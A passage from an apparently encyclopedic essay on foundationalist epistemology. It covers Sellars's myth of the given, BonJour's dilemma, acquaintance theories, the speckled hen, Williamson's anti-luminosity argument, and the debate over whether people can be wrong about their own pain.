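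Other minds are a problem because experience is private. Russell could see the cat's behaviour but could not feel its hunger. Nor could he use other people's agreement to show that the table was real. He heard their words only as sounds, and he had no reason to think anyone was speaking unless he already knew that there was a world beyond his sense-data. He again appealed to simplicity, arguing that it is very hard to believe that speech does not express thought, and that the existence of other people best explains the speech he heard. But he could check that speech and thought go together only in his own case.

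Russell did not claim that these arguments were conclusive. He said that people believe in an external world by instinct, before they have any argument for it, and that only a conflict with other beliefs could give them a reason to abandon an instinctive belief. This greatly enlarges the foundation, which now includes the belief that objects correspond to sense-data. Russell held that belief with "a slight doubt". The beliefs in the foundation also gain support from fitting together. Chisholm added principles for when perception, memory and agreement among beliefs justify a conclusion about the world. These principles may well be correct, but they are not reports of anyone's experience.

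Strawson thinks that no such addition could make bare sensory contents an adequate foundation for knowledge. He argues that people know there are tables, and that these contents could never justify a belief in anything beyond themselves, so knowledge must have some other basis. Anyone persuaded by Russell's argument from simplicity will deny the second premise. Strawson himself holds that people are given experience as of tables and chairs, not just patches of colour. Wilfrid Sellars had made a more radical objection in 1956, arguing that a bare sensation cannot justify even the belief that something looks red.

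## How can an experience justify a belief?

Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), attacked what he called the myth of the given. He rejected the idea that merely having a sensation is already knowledge, which a person can have before learning anything and then use to support everything else they know. He did accept that people see some things to be so without inferring them. He began with sense-data because they were the usual example, but he thought philosophers who treated physical objects, or how things appear, as given in the same way were making the same mistake.

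People know facts, such as the fact that a patch is red, but the patch itself is a thing rather than a fact. The phrase "knowledge by acquaintance" makes this difference easy to miss, because in English one can also know John or the President. A sense-datum theorist can stipulate that "knowing" a patch means knowing some fact about it without inference. But then the patch is given only in the sense that someone knows a fact about it, so its being given can't explain how they know that fact.

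Sellars then set out three claims that the sense-datum theorists wanted to keep:

- **A.** Anyone who senses a red patch knows, without inference, that it is red.
- **B.** Nobody has to learn how to sense red patches.
- **C.** People do have to learn how to know facts of the form "this is such-and-such".

Any two of these rule out the third. For example, a newborn baby with colic feels pain without having learned to, as B implies. If A holds for pains as well as patches, the baby knows that it is in pain. But to know that, it would have to class what it feels with other pains, and if C is true, it has not yet learned to class anything.

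A theorist who gives up B, the claim that the ability to sense is unlearned, can no longer say that sense-data are like the tickles and itches people have from birth. Giving up C, the claim that the ability to classify things is learned, would contradict most empiricists, who thought that classifying takes training and perhaps language. Sellars gave up A, the claim that sensing is a way of knowing. In his view, a person may need a sensation of red to see that a tomato is red, but the sensation is not itself knowledge of anything.

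He also had an explanation of why A had seemed so obvious. A sensation, such as the throb in a stubbed toe, makes no claim, so it can be neither mistaken nor correct. Philosophers who wanted knowledge that was safe from error noticed that sensations cannot be mistaken and took them to be always correct.

### The green tie

A foundationalist can reply that knowledge rests on beliefs about how things look, which do make claims. Sellars answered with a story about John, who sells neckties. When John's shop gets electric lighting, he tells a friend that a tie is green. They take it outside, and John sees that it is blue. Back indoors, he is still just as inclined to call it green, but he now knows it is blue, and he learns to say that it *looks* green.

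When John says the tie "is green", he commits himself to a view about its colour. When he says it "looks green", he reports having the kind of experience that would ordinarily lead him to that view, without committing himself to it. So he cannot understand "looks green" unless he already understands "is green", and for that he must know something about which conditions are good for telling colours. If Sellars is right, people can't start with knowledge of appearances alone and derive their knowledge of physical objects from it, because they would already need to know about physical objects to have beliefs about appearances. The story also suggests that someone who says a chair looks red seems unable to be wrong because they have hardly claimed anything.

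Sellars gives a plausible account of how people learn to talk about appearances, but it shows less than he wanted. The order in which someone learns two concepts does not settle which belief supports which. A child may learn what "seven" means by counting fingers, but an adult's reason for believing that seven is more than five has nothing to do with fingers. The account also fits pain badly, because nothing comparable to checking a colour in daylight can show that a pain that seems to hurt does not. For inner states, Sellars told a different story, about people who at first talk only about public things. They develop a theory that posits thoughts and sensations to explain one another's behaviour, so "I am in pain" is at first a theoretical claim. Later they train themselves to report their own thoughts and sensations without checking how they are behaving.

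Sellars agreed that a trained speaker does not infer "this is green" from anything. But he distinguished two features that philosophers had assumed go together. Knowledge is *non-inferential* if the person did not reach it by reasoning, and *independent* if they could have it while knowing nothing else. A radiologist sees at a glance that a bone is broken, but she would not know it if she knew nothing about X-rays. Sellars thought all observation depends on other knowledge in this way. He held that a report expresses knowledge only if such reports are reliable in the circumstances and the speaker knows that they are.

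This condition seems to start a new regress, since people learn that their reports are reliable by making observations. Sellars replied that the earlier observations need not have been knowledge when the person made them. Adults can remember saying "green" in front of green things as children, and can now use those occasions as evidence of their reliability. This may avoid the regress, but the condition still looks too demanding. A three-year-old who says that her knee hurts surely knows that it does, but she probably has no opinion about whether such reports are reliable.

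### Awareness without words

Sellars's argument depends on his theory that a person must have mastered some language to be aware of a kind or a fact. C follows from this theory, but when he set out the three claims, he did not argue for C and said only that empiricists were strongly inclined to believe it. Anyone who agrees with Russell that people are directly acquainted with general qualities such as whiteness has less reason to accept C.

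One can also accept C and deny that all awareness involves classifying things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person in pain who becomes engrossed in a conversation. It is tempting to say that the pain continued but the person was unaware of it for a while. If so, the awareness that returns when the conversation ends is more than having the pain, and it seems to be less than judging that one has it. The example won't persuade people who find the idea of an unnoticed pain odd, but they may accept an unnoticed fear or desire.

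If there is awareness of this kind, a baby can be aware of its pain without knowing *that* it is in pain, and the foundationalist can reject A and keep the given. Sellars's distinction between a sensation and a fact still stands. The belief "I am in pain" contains a claim that a wordless awareness of the pain lacks, so anyone who thinks the belief rests on the awareness still has to explain how.

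### BonJour's dilemma

While he was still a coherentist, BonJour turned this demand into the best-known argument against the given. He assumed that a belief is justified only if the person has some grasp of a reason for thinking it true. Suppose that "I am in pain" is foundational because it is about a present sensation. BonJour would ask whether the person knows that the belief is of this kind, and that beliefs of this kind are likely to be true. If they don't, then from their point of view the belief might as well be a guess. If they do, its justification depends on other beliefs, so it is not foundational.

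The natural answer is that the person needs no other beliefs, because they are directly aware of the pain. BonJour had a reply to this, which philosophers call the *Sellarsian dilemma*:

1. The person's awareness of the pain either involves applying a concept to it, such as *pain* or *sharp*, or it does not.
2. If it does, the person might have applied the concept wrongly, so they need a reason for applying it.
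3. That reason will need a further reason, and the regress has not stopped.
4. If the awareness involves no concepts, it makes no claim and needs no justification.
5. But something that makes no claim cannot give a person a reason to believe one.
6. So in neither case does the awareness provide a foundation.

This argument does not depend on Sellars's theory of how people acquire concepts. *Prodigal Epistemology* goes further and argues that BonJour still accepted the philosophy of mind that Sellars had criticised.

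BonJour's demand is too strong if a person can grasp a reason only by having a further justified belief. That belief would have to meet the same demand, so the person would need infinitely many justified beliefs, and *Theory of Knowledge* objects that many of these would be too complex for anyone to grasp. Coherentists would face the same problem, because they would need a justified belief that their beliefs cohere and another that coherence makes beliefs likely to be true. But the dilemma doesn't depend on this version of the demand, because we can raise it just by asking how being aware of a pain gives a person any reason to think they are in pain.

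### Must a reason be a claim?

Donald Davidson defended step 5 by arguing that sensations cannot stand in logical relations to beliefs. He concluded that a sensation can only cause a belief, and that citing a belief's cause does not justify the belief. Hasan (2013), in *Internalist Foundationalism and the Sellarsian Dilemma*, replies that a relation can be both causal and supportive. The belief that Fred has cancer helps cause the belief that he will die soon, and nobody thinks this stops the first belief from being a reason for the second.

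Hasan describes two ways an experience and a belief can be related without either being a premise for the other. The belief can describe the experience accurately, as "I have a headache" does when the person has one. It can also explain the experience. Paul Moser, who proposed this second relation, thought a proposition can make it understandable why an experience is as it is, much as a scientific hypothesis explains events and not just statements about them.

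An experience does not justify a belief merely because the belief accurately describes or explains it. A person may be right that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy but have no reason to believe it. Similarly, a person whose visual field is crowded with shapes, one of which is a red pentagon, may believe that it contains a red pentagon without being justified. Explanation also has trouble accounting for how pain justifies the belief "I am in pain". "I bit my tongue" can explain why someone feels as they do, but "I am in pain" mostly just describes how they feel.

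Still, these examples weaken Davidson's argument. A pain is directly relevant to the belief "I am in pain" because it makes the belief true. But this does not explain how the person grasps that the pain is relevant.

Michael Huemer's *phenomenal conservatism* offers a way around step 2. On this view, if something seems true to a person, they have some justification for believing it unless they have reasons against it. A seeming has content that can be true or false, but it is not a belief. For example, two lines of equal length can still seem unequal to someone who has measured them, and nobody asks that person to justify how the lines seem. So a mental state may not need justification just because its content can be true or false.

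Hasan doubts that a seeming gives the person a reason either. If a table seems red to someone, he thinks, that person still needs a reason to believe that it is red and not just lit that way, and the seeming does not supply one. This objection matters only to someone who accepts BonJour's demand that people grasp their reasons. Such a person will want to know why pain would be any different, since it might *seem* to Churchland's spy, for a moment, that the ice cube hurts.

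### Awareness built into the pain

BonJour later gave up coherentism and defended the given himself. He came to think that a conscious state includes an awareness of its own content, whereas some philosophers hold that a mental state is conscious only when the person has a separate thought about it. On his view, someone who consciously believes that they are eating a sandwich is aware of what they believe without having another thought about the belief. Likewise, a person in pain is aware of how it hurts simply by being in pain.

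On BonJour's later view, this justifies the belief "I am in pain" only if the person also attends to the pain, consciously believes that they are in pain, and directly recognises (or is in an ideal position to recognise) that the belief fits what they feel. The last condition is supposed to answer BonJour's own dilemma, since a person who sees that the belief fits the pain has grasped why the pain is relevant.

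The philosopher Richard Fumerton objected that built-in awareness leads to a regress. If every experience must include awareness of itself, then a pain together with the awareness of it is also an experience and must include a second awareness, and so on forever. Hasan thinks this misreads BonJour. The built-in awareness is awareness of the hurting and need not also be awareness of the whole state it belongs to, just as someone can be absorbed in a film without noticing that they are watching one.

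Hasan's own objection is harder to answer. BonJour describes recognising the fit as a kind of judgment. The person might judge wrongly, so by step 2 they need a reason for the judgment. If that reason is another judgment that the first one fits the facts, the regress returns. BonJour replied that asking for a further judgment would be excessively intellectual, because the person is already aware of both the belief and the pain. But if that awareness is enough to justify the judgment of fit, it is hard to see why it wasn't enough to justify "I am in pain".

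### Three acts of acquaintance

Hasan thinks that Fumerton's theory does better. Fumerton requires a person who believes that they are in pain to be acquainted with three things:

- the pain;
- the thought that they are in pain;
- the correspondence between the thought and the pain.

None of these acts is a judgment, so none of them needs a justification, and step 2 does not apply. When all three occur together, everything that makes the thought true is before the person's mind, and Fumerton thinks the person could want nothing more. He can grant that no single act justifies the belief and still hold that the three together do, because he thinks a whole can have a feature that its parts lack.

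The third act, awareness that the thought corresponds to the pain, is the doubtful one. Someone who holds a paint sample against a wall can see whether the two match, because both have a colour. A thought about pain does not hurt, so it can't be compared with the pain in the same way, and many philosophers find nothing in their experience that they would call awareness of the correspondence.

Hasan answers that having this awareness may be much easier than verifying that one has it. To verify it in the way Fumerton describes, a person would need to be acquainted with their own acquaintance with the correspondence, with the thought that they have this acquaintance, and with the correspondence between that thought and the acquaintance. Because this is difficult, a person could have the awareness and honestly deny it. This explains how the critics could be mistaken, but it gives them no reason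 to think that they are. Hasan also makes a more positive suggestion, which he admits is controversial and which in effect returns to Russell. If thinking about pain already involves awareness of the general quality of painfulness, then the person can compare that quality directly with what they feel.

Another difficulty concerns the "I" in "I am in pain". Fumerton treats acquaintance as a relation between a self and its states. He also thinks that people can be acquainted with their own acquaintance. This seems to require awareness of a self, and it is unclear what that awareness would be like. Hasan replies that a person can see that one line is longer than another without being aware of the exact length of either. Perhaps someone can likewise be aware of standing in a relation to a pain without being directly aware of themselves.

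So far the theory gives the belief an infallible ground, but Fumerton did not want to limit foundations to such cases. He allowed that a person can be justified in believing something false if they are acquainted with a fact very similar to the one that would make it true. For example, someone with an itch might be justified in believing that they have a mild pain. Critics including Huemer doubt that an acquaintance theory can allow this. The thought that they are in pain doesn't correspond to the itch, so the person can't be acquainted with a correspondence between them.

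McGrew avoids the problem of correspondence by making the experience part of the belief about it.

### Does acquaintance reassure anyone?

Michael Bergmann raised a different objection in 2006, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which questions why anyone would want a theory like Fumerton's. *Externalists* hold that a belief can be justified by something the believer is unaware of, such as a reliable process in the brain. Their opponents complain that this gives the believer no assurance, since for all the believer can tell, the belief is a guess. Bergmann thinks the same is true of acquaintance. Suppose a person is acquainted with the pain, the thought and the correspondence, but does not believe that they are acquainted with them. In his view, the person has no assurance unless they also justifiably believe that all these relations hold. The regress begins again if Fumerton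 requires that belief, but without it he loses the advantage he claimed over the externalists.

Hasan answers that acquaintance with the correspondence makes a difference from the person's own point of view, even if they have no belief about it. Suppose a follower of Sellars convinces someone that nobody is ever acquainted with correspondence. Hasan doesn't see why this should matter when that person next has a headache. They are still aware of the headache and of its match with their thought, whatever they call that awareness.

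For severe pain, Hasan's answer is convincing. A person with a broken ankle is not like someone making a guess, and adding the belief "my thought corresponds to my pain" would not reassure them. Bergmann could reply that the pain merely causes an overwhelming conviction, and that a conviction can be overwhelming without being justified. This is a fair point, but the person also has the pain itself and is attending to it. Anyone who says that this gives them no reason to believe they are in pain until they form a second belief must explain how the second belief could provide one.

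The case for acquaintance is weaker for more specific beliefs. Suppose a person looks at a patch of fuchsia and believes that it is fuchsia. They are right, and they are directly aware of the colour, but they may be so bad at identifying shades that the belief is little better than a lucky guess. Fumerton can say that they are not justified because they are not acquainted with the correspondence between the thought and the colour. But then direct awareness of a feature of one's experience is not enough to justify a true belief about what that feature is.

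## Can beliefs keep up with the detail of experience?

The fuchsia patch is a mild case of a problem that Gilbert Ryle raised for A. J. Ayer. Suppose someone glances at a speckled hen with 48 speckles in view. On the sense-datum theory, this person is directly aware of an appearance, which presumably has 48 speckles too. If people could never be wrong about appearances, this person couldn't be wrong about how many speckles the hen appeared to have, yet they could easily guess 45.

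If the appearance does have 48 speckles, the guess of 45 is a counterexample to infallibility. The hen is also a problem for the view that direct awareness of an experience is enough to justify beliefs about it. If the person guesses 48, their belief is true and they are aware of the speckles, but they have no more justification for "48" than for "47". If the hen had three speckles, a glance would justify "three". The person is aware of the speckles in both cases, so justification must require something more than awareness.

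Ernest Sosa has raised this point against foundationalists. He thinks that "aware" has two meanings. In one sense, people are aware of everything they experience, including all 48 speckles, but this awareness doesn't justify any belief about how many there are. In the other sense, people are aware only of what they notice. Noticing that there are 48 speckles involves already believing it, so the belief can't rest on noticing it. Sosa's own explanation is that people can reliably recognise three speckles at a glance but not 48.

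### How many speckles does the experience have?

Ayer replied that although the hen has 48 speckles, the sense-datum has no definite number. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm thought this left Ayer with two bad options. If it is neither true nor false that the sense-datum has 48 speckles, Ayer must give up the logical law that every statement is either true or false. If the sense-datum has many speckles but no particular number of them, this is like saying the Second World War would be won in 1943 but not in any month of 1943.

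The second objection is strong if a sense-datum is an object with speckles on it, but weaker if an experience is more like a report, since a reporter can write that many people joined a march without giving a number. *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen* argues that vision often works like this, picking up a general property without the more specific ones. The philosopher Michael Tye held that people don't see each of the speckles, and Fred Dretske held that they do. Nanay (2009) thinks each is right about some hens.

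So Ayer's reply may work for a quick glance at a hen with many speckles. It doesn't help when someone clearly sees each of eight speckles but thinks there are seven, or sees a very slightly curved line and thinks it is straight.

Another reply is that awareness of a feature justifies a belief about it only if the person attends to that feature. But Chisholm (1942), in *The Problem of the Speckled Hen*, denied that unnoticed features were the main difficulty. He thought the more serious one was that "we are unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice". A person can attend to the whole array of speckles and still have no idea how many there are. They could attend to the speckles one at a time, but that is counting, and it relies on remembering which speckles they have counted.

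Chisholm concluded that only beliefs about simple features of experience are foundational. For most people, these features include looking green, looking triangular and having five or fewer speckles, but they exclude having 48 speckles or a thousand sides. The list varies from person to person, since a small child, for example, may not recognise a triangle at a glance. Chisholm's test is whether the person would need further evidence, such as a count, to be justified in the belief. This test sorts the cases correctly, but it doesn't explain why awareness is enough for five speckles and not for 48.

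Some philosophers have used the example of the speckled hen to argue that no "real" sensations lie behind people's judgments about how things appear. Fantl and Howell (2003), in *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens*, reply that the example counts only against the assumption that introspective reports are certain. Their conclusion is more sensible, because a person who miscounts the speckles has still seen some.

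Fumerton better explains the difference between three speckles and 48, because his theory requires acquaintance with facts and with their match to the person's thought. In *Acquaintance and Fallible Non-Inferential Justification*, Tucker illustrates the first requirement with a squirrel. A person can see a squirrel, and see that something is moving, without seeing *that* it is a squirrel. Likewise, a person can be acquainted with a 48-speckled sensation, and with the fact that it has many speckles, but not with the fact that it has 48. Without acquaintance with that last fact, a person who correctly guesses 48 is not justified in believing it.

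But why can people be acquainted with the fact that there are three speckles and not with the fact that there are 48? The obvious answer is that they are good at recognising threes, and Sosa will say that this ability justifies the belief. Fumerton could reply that good eyesight explains why someone can read a distant sign, but what they see justifies their belief about it. This reply is fair, but it leaves him relying on people's abilities when he says which facts they can be acquainted with.

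### Facts that nearly match

Someone who looks carefully at eight speckles and believes that there are seven seems to have some justification, even though the belief is false. Fumerton can treat this like the case of someone who mistakes an itch for a mild pain. On this account, the false belief is justified by acquaintance with a fact similar to the one that would make it true, with the thought, and with the close but imperfect correspondence between them.

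Tucker first points out that the person with the itch might also be acquainted with the perfect match between the itch and the thought "this is not pain". They would then have fallible justification for believing that they are in pain and infallible justification for believing that they are not. He thinks Fumerton can solve this problem by adding that the stronger justification defeats the weaker.

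Tucker's main objection concerns which fact the person is acquainted with. If it is the fact that the sensation is a painless itch, that fact rules out pain, so it can't support the belief that the sensation is a pain, however similar the two are. Likewise, if someone knows that they are talking to Mary, this gives them no reason to think that they are talking to her identical twin Sherry.

Suppose instead that the person is acquainted only with the fact that the sensation resembles a pain. Resemblance is a reason to believe that something belongs to a kind only if one has reason to think that this sort of resemblance is a good sign of belonging to that kind. For example, Tucker's Toyota minivan looks much more like his friend's Honda minivan than like a Toyota sports car. People have to learn from experience which similarities matter, and they rely on memory to use what they learned. Fumerton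 counts justification from memory as inferential, so the belief that the sensation is a pain would not be foundational.

Hasan suggests instead that a person can be directly aware of a sensation's *seeming* to be a pain, and that this justifies the belief that it is a pain if the seeming makes that belief probable. Tucker asks why it would. If the reason is that such seemings have usually been right in the past, the justification is again partly inferential. If seemings make their contents probable by nature, then how a table seems should also justify beliefs about the table. That position is close to Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, and accepting it means giving up the classical view that beliefs about physical objects need support from beliefs about experience.

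Ted Poston raises a different worry, which Tucker reports. Fumerton claimed that acquaintance gives people a kind of assurance, and Poston argues that this is hard to reconcile with acquaintance supporting false beliefs. The worry is reasonable, because the person with the itch has nothing before their mind that would make the belief true. Tucker thinks it shows only that Fumerton can't have everything he wants.

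Fumerton could give up fallible acquaintance. He would then have to say that a person who mistakes eight speckles for seven has no foundational justification for believing there are seven. That seems acceptable, since they can usually appeal to their past success in judging small numbers.

### Feeling cold without knowing it

A foundationalist who agrees with Chisholm can concede that we may be wrong about experiences as detailed as that of the speckled hen, and claim infallibility only about simple ones. Timothy Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) applies to those too. He calls a condition *luminous* if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are, meaning that they would know it if they did everything they could to decide the question. He allows that trivial conditions, such as existing, may be luminous, but denies that feeling cold or being in pain is.

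Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, describes a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold. Let t₀, t₁ and so on up to tₙ be times one millisecond apart, from dawn to noon. (If the morning lasts six hours, n is 21.6 million.) Write Cᵢ for "she feels cold at tᵢ" and K(Cᵢ) for "she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold". The argument has four premises:

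1. **C₀.** She feels cold at dawn.
2. **Not Cₙ.** She does not feel cold at noon.
3. **If Cᵢ, then K(Cᵢ).** If feeling cold is luminous, she is in a position to know that she feels cold whenever she does. She is doing everything she can to decide, so she does know.
4. **If K(Cᵢ), then Cᵢ₊₁.** If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.

These premises contradict one another. She feels cold at t₀, so by premise 3 she knows it, and by premise 4 she feels cold at t₁. By premise 3 she knows that too, so by premise 4 she feels cold at t₂. Repeating this n times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts premise 2. The first two premises are part of the story, so either premise 3 or premise 4 must be false. Williamson rejects premise 3. He holds that at some moment she feels cold and is not in a position to know it.

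The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But premise 4 says only that if she *knows* that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. The same paradox would require the stronger premise that whenever she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Premise 4 alone leads to no contradiction, because she can stop knowing that she feels cold while she still feels slightly cold.

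Williamson defends premise 4 by arguing that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker gives the example of a pessimist who believes that his lottery ticket will lose. He is right, but he doesn't know it, because the balls could have bounced a little differently and made his ticket win, and he would still have believed it would lose. Similarly, a millisecond after the last moment at which the woman feels cold, she feels almost exactly the same, but no longer cold. If she still believes then that she feels cold, she is wrong, and her belief a millisecond earlier was too close to error to be knowledge.

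But Berker points out that she might stop believing that she feels cold at exactly the moment she stops feeling cold, in which case she is never wrong. Williamson can't assume that she always believes whatever she believed a millisecond earlier, because then she would still believe at noon that she feels cold.

Srinivasan fills this gap with the psychological claim that people who believe something in one situation are disposed to believe it in very similar situations. For example, someone who thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot is disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. So even if the woman happens to change her mind at the right moment, she could easily have gone on believing that she felt cold, and that possibility is enough to prevent her from knowing.

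### If the belief can't outlast the feeling

This defence assumes that the woman could believe that she feels cold when she doesn't. Berker objects that defenders of luminosity often deny this. They may hold that someone who has done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold will believe that they feel cold only if they do. Assuming otherwise begs the question against them.

Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, describes one way beliefs could keep up with experience. He imagines Mr Davis, in whom a single brain state is both the feeling of cold and a belief that he feels cold. The belief ends when the feeling does, so it is never false. Mr Davis can also make ordinary judgments about how he feels, which are separate from the feeling, and Weatherson accepts that Williamson may be right about those.

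Weatherson uses an arithmetic example to argue that Mr Davis's belief that he feels cold can be knowledge. Suppose Mr Davis guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. The sum could not have been anything else, so what he believes is true in every similar situation. He still doesn't know it, because the same brain state could easily have been a belief that the answer is 338. Weatherson concludes that safety from error should require the belief itself, whatever its content, to be true in similar situations. Mr Davis's belief that he feels cold meets this requirement, because that very belief could not exist without the feeling.

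Srinivasan answers with a second version of Williamson's argument, which allows that belief and feeling start and stop together. She thinks that knowledge requires more than the absence of nearby false beliefs. In one example, Mirra looks at a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. She is 70% confident that the first row consists of barns and 69% confident that the second does. If belief requires at least 70% confidence, she has no false belief, but Srinivasan finds it odd to say that she knows the first row is barns when she is almost as confident that the fakes are. Similarly, just after the woman stops feeling cold, she is still almost as confident that she feels cold as she was a millisecond earlier.

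Berker had already argued that this standard is too strict. He imagined someone whose confidence that she feels cold falls exactly as the feeling fades, and who stops believing she feels cold exactly when she no longer does. Her beliefs seem as reliable as they could be. Srinivasan disagrees, and compares this person with Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. When a glass is a fifth full, Henry is 20% confident that it is at least half full, although it obviously isn't.

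Srinivasan then considers a much better judge, Henrietta, who watches glasses drain. Henrietta's confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until it almost is, then climbs steeply to 80%, her threshold for belief, just as it becomes true. But a moment earlier she was 79% confident of something false and had some tendency to act on it. Srinivasan concludes that when the glass is exactly half empty, Henrietta doesn't yet know that it is at least half empty, and that she could know it then only if her confidence jumped rather than climbing.

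Physical systems rarely make such jumps. Berker's example is a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. It can't change colour instantaneously, but people could still rely on it. Srinivasan replies that her standard is not very demanding, since even Henry sometimes knows that a glass is at least half full. The standard rules out knowledge only in borderline cases.

Srinivasan's first defence is persuasive if the feeling and the belief are separate. If they are inseparable, the outcome depends on whether being nearly confident enough to believe a falsehood can prevent someone from knowing a truth. The barn and glass examples don't settle this, because it is quite natural to say that Henrietta knows the glass is half empty as soon as it is. Other critics think luminosity fails even if Williamson's argument against it also fails. *Anti-luminosity* rejects his argument about feeling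 cold but still concludes that people do not always know whether they feel cold.

### Missing a feeling and inventing one

Even if Williamson is right, most foundationalists can keep their view, because it is about justification rather than knowledge. Berker calls a condition *lustrous* if, whenever a person is in it, they are in a position to believe with justification that they are in it. Premise 4 has no plausible counterpart for justification. A person can be justified in believing something false, so being close to error does not prevent justification. Whenever the woman feels cold, and for a few milliseconds after she stops, she may be justified in believing that she feels cold.

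De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that even if Williamson's reasoning shows that knowledge is not luminous, it can't simply be carried over to belief. He considers people's access to their own beliefs, and calls a state *bright* if anyone in it is in a position to believe that they are.

Foundationalists who need luminous states face a harder problem, and Weatherson does not think his reply to Williamson solves it. Whether anyone's mind works like Mr Davis's is an open question. If all knowledge depended on luminous states, whether anyone knows anything would also be an open question, and Weatherson thinks it plainly isn't. A foundationalist could reply that since people do know things, some of their states must be luminous, but this would require a strong independent reason to think that knowledge needs luminous foundations.

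None of this refutes infallibility. Luminosity fails if someone feels cold without being in a position to know it, whereas infallibility fails if someone believes that they feel cold when they don't. A cautious person who stopped believing that she felt cold slightly before the feeling ended would miss its last moments, but she would never have a false belief about it.

Neither version of Williamson's argument provides a case against infallibility. Srinivasan's first defence assumes that people are fallible about feeling cold, because it takes for granted that the woman could believe she feels cold when she doesn't. Her second defence allows that, after careful attention, the woman believes she feels cold exactly when she does. If that is necessarily so, the woman's belief is infallible, and Srinivasan concludes that the woman would still sometimes feel cold without knowing it.

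## If a belief and an experience are two things, can they come apart?

David Armstrong argued that someone could believe they feel cold when they don't, because the belief and the feeling are two separate things. Srinivasan's first defence assumes that such a mistake is possible. Ayer had reasoned in much the same way in 1956, but Armstrong turned the point into the best-known argument against infallibility, first in a 1963 paper and then in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968).

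### The brain scanning itself

Armstrong believed that mental states are brain states and that introspection is "a self-scanning process in the brain". One process picks up information about another, much as the senses pick up information about the world. He thought introspection provides only this information, and that the information can be wrong.

He rejected the rival idea that introspection works like a searchlight shining on mental states. In his view, anger is a state that tends to produce angry behaviour, and it is hard to see how a searchlight could reveal a tendency. He compared introspection to feeling something press against one's skin, when a person can tell how hard it is pressing without knowing what it is.

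The brain may also scan one of its own scans, then scan the second scan, and so on. Because the brain is finite, the series must end with a scan that is not itself scanned. Armstrong saw nothing special in this last scan, since the brain could have scanned it too. But he held that no scan could scan itself, because a mental state cannot be aware of itself "any more than a man can eat himself up".

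Armstrong thought that introspection can go wrong in the same way as perception does when someone mistakes a bush for a bear. For example, a man's fear might cause him to believe that he is angry. Such errors rarely come to light because nobody else can look into his mind and correct him. Armstrong expected that a better science of the brain could expose some of them. The man might then know that he was afraid while still seeming to himself to be angry.

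This example won't trouble defenders of infallibility who have already given up their claims about emotions. To reach pain, Armstrong needed a more general argument, and he based it on Hume's view that no object, considered in itself, implies the existence of any other:

1. A person's belief that they are in pain is distinct from their pain.
2. If two things are distinct, either could exist without the other. (This is *Hume's principle*.)
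3. So the belief could exist without the pain.
4. The belief would then be false, so people are not infallible about pain.

Philosophers call this the *distinct existences argument*. If P is "I am in pain" and the diamond means "possibly", step 3 is ◇(B(P) ∧ ¬P), which contradicts the claim of infallibility, □(B(P) → P).

Armstrong defended step 1 by arguing that the alternative is circular. If being in pain consisted partly in being aware of something, that something would have to be the pain, so an account of what pain is would already mention pain. He thought this was as bad as saying that to be a cat is, in part, to be the offspring of cats.

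### Jackson's defence

In *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*, Jackson (1973) replied to Armstrong and several others. He argued that nobody had yet given a decisive reason to deny that people are infallible about pain, though he didn't try to prove that they are.

Two of Armstrong's other arguments concerned memory. A person who says "I was in pain a moment ago" may be completely certain, but everyone agrees that there is no contradiction in supposing them wrong. Armstrong moved the pain closer and closer to the present, and asked how the last fraction of a second could make a mistake that never happens logically impossible. Jackson replied that he was certain his table was not both brown and not brown now, and equally certain that it had not turned brown within the last millionth of a second. Supposing him wrong is contradictory only in the first case, so a fraction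 of a second can make a logical difference without changing how certain someone feels.

Armstrong also pointed out that it takes time to say "I am in pain now". At the start of the sentence, the speaker can't be sure that the pain will last until the end, and by the end they must rely on memory for the start. Jackson replied that infallibility is a claim about what people believe, so it doesn't matter how long a sentence takes to say. The claim is that if a person believes at a certain moment that they are in pain at that moment, they are. This answers the argument as Armstrong put it. But if pain causes the belief, as Armstrong thought, there is also a delay between the two, and the pain might stop before the belief begins.

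Other critics argued that believing that a sensation is a pain means classing it with other pains, which one might misremember. Jackson distinguished two meanings of this claim. If the belief is that the sensation is like particular sensations from the past, memory can fail. But a person can believe that they are in pain without thinking of any earlier pain, and can also believe that a sensation is the first of its kind. If the belief is only that the sensation is like any other pains there may be, the comparison adds no new source of error.

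A variant of the argument is that people must remember what the word "pain" means. Jackson replied that a Frenchman who knows no English can believe that he is in pain without believing that the word "pain" applies to him. Dogs presumably believe that they are in pain without having any beliefs about words. So a mistake about a word needn't be a mistake about a sensation. Jackson is right about this, but BonJour's dilemma was about applying concepts, which a person might misapply without having any word in mind.

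Armstrong took another argument from Wittgenstein, summed up in the slogan "If you can't be wrong, you can't be right either." Jackson's counterexample was the belief "I exist", which can't be wrong and is plainly right.

Jackson also considered a case much like Churchland's spy, which he took from the philosopher Don Locke. A blindfolded man who expects a red-hot poker screams when someone pushes ice against his stomach. Jackson was willing to suppose that the man feels only cold, but thought the man needn't believe that he is in pain. The man believes that a red-hot poker is touching him and that red-hot pokers cause painful heat. It follows from these beliefs that he is in pain, but people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. It is a strain to deny that a screaming man believes he is in pain, but Jackson's description is enough to show that the case doesn't settle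 whether someone can believe he is in pain when he isn't.

Suppose that scientists have found one brain state that always accompanies the belief that one is in pain and another that always accompanies pain, and one day they observe the first without the second. Jackson agreed that they would have strong evidence of a false belief, but denied that a false belief would therefore be possible. He imagined a brilliant and cautious mathematician who has never been wrong about what is a theorem. If she now says that one statement is a theorem and another is not, we have strong evidence for both claims. But the second statement might follow from the first, in which case her claims cannot both be true. Similarly, a defender of infallibility can say that one of the scientists' correlations has failed.

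### Husbands and colours

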